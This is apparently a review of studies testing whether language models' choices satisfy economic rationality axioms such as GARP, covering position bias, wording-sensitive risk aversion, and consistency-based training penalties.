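A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, called a logit. At a temperature of 1, the gap between the logits for A and B is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B. Noisy rationality has the same form, with utilities in place of logits. Economists usually have to estimate these values from choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read them directly from open-weight models. For most of the proprietary models, they asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

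| Condition | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Choose A and B equally often when they are identical | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models did well on the first two conditions, which concern returns and risks, and much worse on the last two, which concern features that should not matter. GPT-4o, for example, scored 1.000 on both of the first two, but 0.009 on identical portfolios and 0.301 when a worse option was added. On the last condition, a threefold change in the odds gives a score of 0.5.

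In an appendix, Buchanan and Foster report that the position of an option sometimes affected the open-weight models' choices even when the two portfolios differed. They showed the models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same letter both times, which means that position decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14 per cent of pairs where a higher return came with higher risk and in 42 per cent of pairs designed to be about equally good. These results contradict the claim in their main text that position affects choices only when the portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequences.

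The high transitivity scores do not reflect this problem, because Buchanan and Foster first average out the effect of position. Suppose a model's logits favour portfolio Y over X by 1, but favour whichever portfolio comes first by 1.5. The model's most likely answer is then whichever portfolio comes first. Averaging over both orders shows the underlying preference for Y, but someone who asks once, with X first, will probably get X.

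### How stable the measured risk attitudes are

Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's risk aversion. They assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is μ − β(μ² + σ²), so a higher β means greater risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. At a β of 0.003, a portfolio with an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 35 per cent has a higher utility than one with 6 and 20 per cent, but at 0.011 the order reverses. An investor's choice of model could therefore determine which portfolio they hold.

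These differences between models depend partly on wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open-weight models with a compact layout and with more neutral sentences. The table gives the estimated β for three of the models.

| Model | Original wording | Compact layout | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
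| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma's estimate hardly changed, but Llama was the second most risk-averse of the seven models under the original wording, almost indifferent to risk in the compact layout, and the most risk-averse with neutral sentences. For a model like Llama, a β estimated from one prompt doesn't measure a stable attitude to risk.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before answering, the effect of position grew relative to the effect of returns in all four. For Llama 3.1 (8B), coming first had the same effect as about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. In one of the other models, the effect switched to favouring the second option.

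Reasoning may still help with other kinds of consistency. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but substantially fewer when models reasoned more. The two findings are compatible because a model can rank options more consistently and still be influenced by their order.

### Fitting utilities to what a model chooses

Researchers can fit utilities to choices between any outcomes, not just portfolios. They ask a model to choose one outcome from each of many pairs, then find the utilities that best predict how often it picks each outcome.

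Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility and have increasingly coherent values, though some of their apparent goals are undesirable. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) later found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested models' preferences, so Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested.

The portfolio results show that fitted utilities can mislead. The utilities may change when the researcher rephrases the question, as Llama's did. The order of the options can also mislead. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels a constant advantage for the first option, but it also makes a model that always picks the first option look exactly like one that is indifferent.

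The third is forcing a choice. If a prompt allows only A or B, a model has no way to express indifference, decline to choose or ask for more information. Llama 3.1 (70B) gave about a quarter of its probability to answers other than the two letters, and the fitted utilities reflect only how it divided the rest between A and B. A fit can also be good for some pairs and meaningless for others, so researchers need to report which comparisons give the same result when the wording and order change.

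Even a utility function that survives these changes might describe harmful goals, because the axioms do not restrict what an agent prefers. Asking the model about its reasons may not be enough to determine what it values. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully account for their decisions.

### Using the axioms to score and train models

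Evaluating a model usually requires correct answers or human ratings, but Andrews points out that consistency tests require neither. A developer could generate budget questions automatically, collect the model's answers and calculate 1 minus the Afriat index. The developer could report this number as a measure of inconsistency or use it as a penalty in training. GARP is necessary and sufficient for utility maximisation, so if a model's choices satisfy it, no other test of those choices could show that the model fails to maximise a utility function.

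As in the giving experiment, data with an Afriat index of 1 can still violate GARP when two bundles cost exactly the same. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if prices vary continuously and at random, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question. Asking each question in a separate conversation helps meet the last condition by keeping earlier answers out of the model's context. Prices in prompts have to be rounded, so in practice ties are unlikely but still possible.

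To account for differences in wording, Andrews suggests describing the same budgets in several ways and scoring all the answers together. The model that bought only A in one format and only B in the other would then receive a penalty of 1/2 instead of zero.

Andrews also suggests that tests with more goods and budgets than the GPT-3.5 experiment used could find more violations. Extra budgets are more likely to reveal violations than extra goods, since random spending over many goods rarely violates GARP.

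When a model divides money between possible events, a stricter test is whether some probabilities and a single concave utility function for money could explain its choices. Suppose a model chooses payoffs of (4, 1) in two events at prices (2, 1), and (3, 2) at prices (3, 2). The choices satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 14 on the second occasion, when the model spent 13. But the model took more money in the first event, and less in the second, when money in the first event was relatively more expensive. Someone who maximises expected utility and dislikes risk would not do this, whatever probabilities they assigned to the events. Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test to language models.

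Andrews proposes these penalties but has not trained a model with them. A model could reduce the GARP penalty to zero by spending everything on the first good regardless of prices, so developers would need other training signals to make its choices useful. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, add that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that the Afriat index is highly sensitive to how researchers design the test.

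Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to be more consistent, using different penalties. They chose a target value of β and adjusted the model until its logits matched the corresponding utilities. Further penalties discouraged it from favouring a position or changing its odds when a worse option appeared. On portfolio questions outside the training data, a model with a target β of 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456, and one with a target of 0.0001 had an estimate of 0.00009.

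Both models became almost neutral between identical portfolios, with scores of about 0.99 instead of 0.84. Other kinds of consistency did not always improve. The model with the higher target scored 0.80 when a worse option appeared, down from 0.92 before training, and 5 of its 120 tested chains of preferences formed cycles. The results concern only portfolio choices, so they do not show whether the trained model would be equally cautious in other decisions, such as buying insurance.

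### Training a forecaster on consistent shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev used GARP to create training data rather than as a penalty. They worked with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers rather than text. Their program generated 50,000 artificial shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, it divided the budget at random and drew again if the result would violate GARP. They then used these records to train additional parameters equal to about 1 to 2 per cent of the model's total.

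The test used data on 154 people from an earlier experiment, each of whom made 50 choices among three goods. The model received each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the later ones, and had to predict those later choices. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP over all 50 choices.

| Number of choices predicted | Mean error before training | Mean error after training |
|---|---|---|
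| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

The error, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual bundles, fell by 31 per cent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 per cent over longer periods. Training on perfectly consistent data therefore helped the model predict people who were mostly inconsistent. When the model predicted ten choices, its forecasts improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. It tended to predict people with higher Afriat indices better, but the correlation of 0.46 was too weak to identify in advance whom the training would help.

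It is not clear how much of the improvement came from GARP. The artificial shoppers also had the same budget as the people in the experiment, bought the same number of goods and always spent all of it. Chronos-2 could have learned from this alone that buying more of one good leaves less money for the others. Beigman and Vohra showed that GARP by itself allows too many patterns of demand to support much prediction, so the result may also depend on which GARP-consistent shoppers the program tends to generate.

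Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model only with the original Chronos-2 and random purchases. Training another copy on artificial shoppers who divide the same budgets at random, without the GARP check, would show how much the axiom itself contributes.
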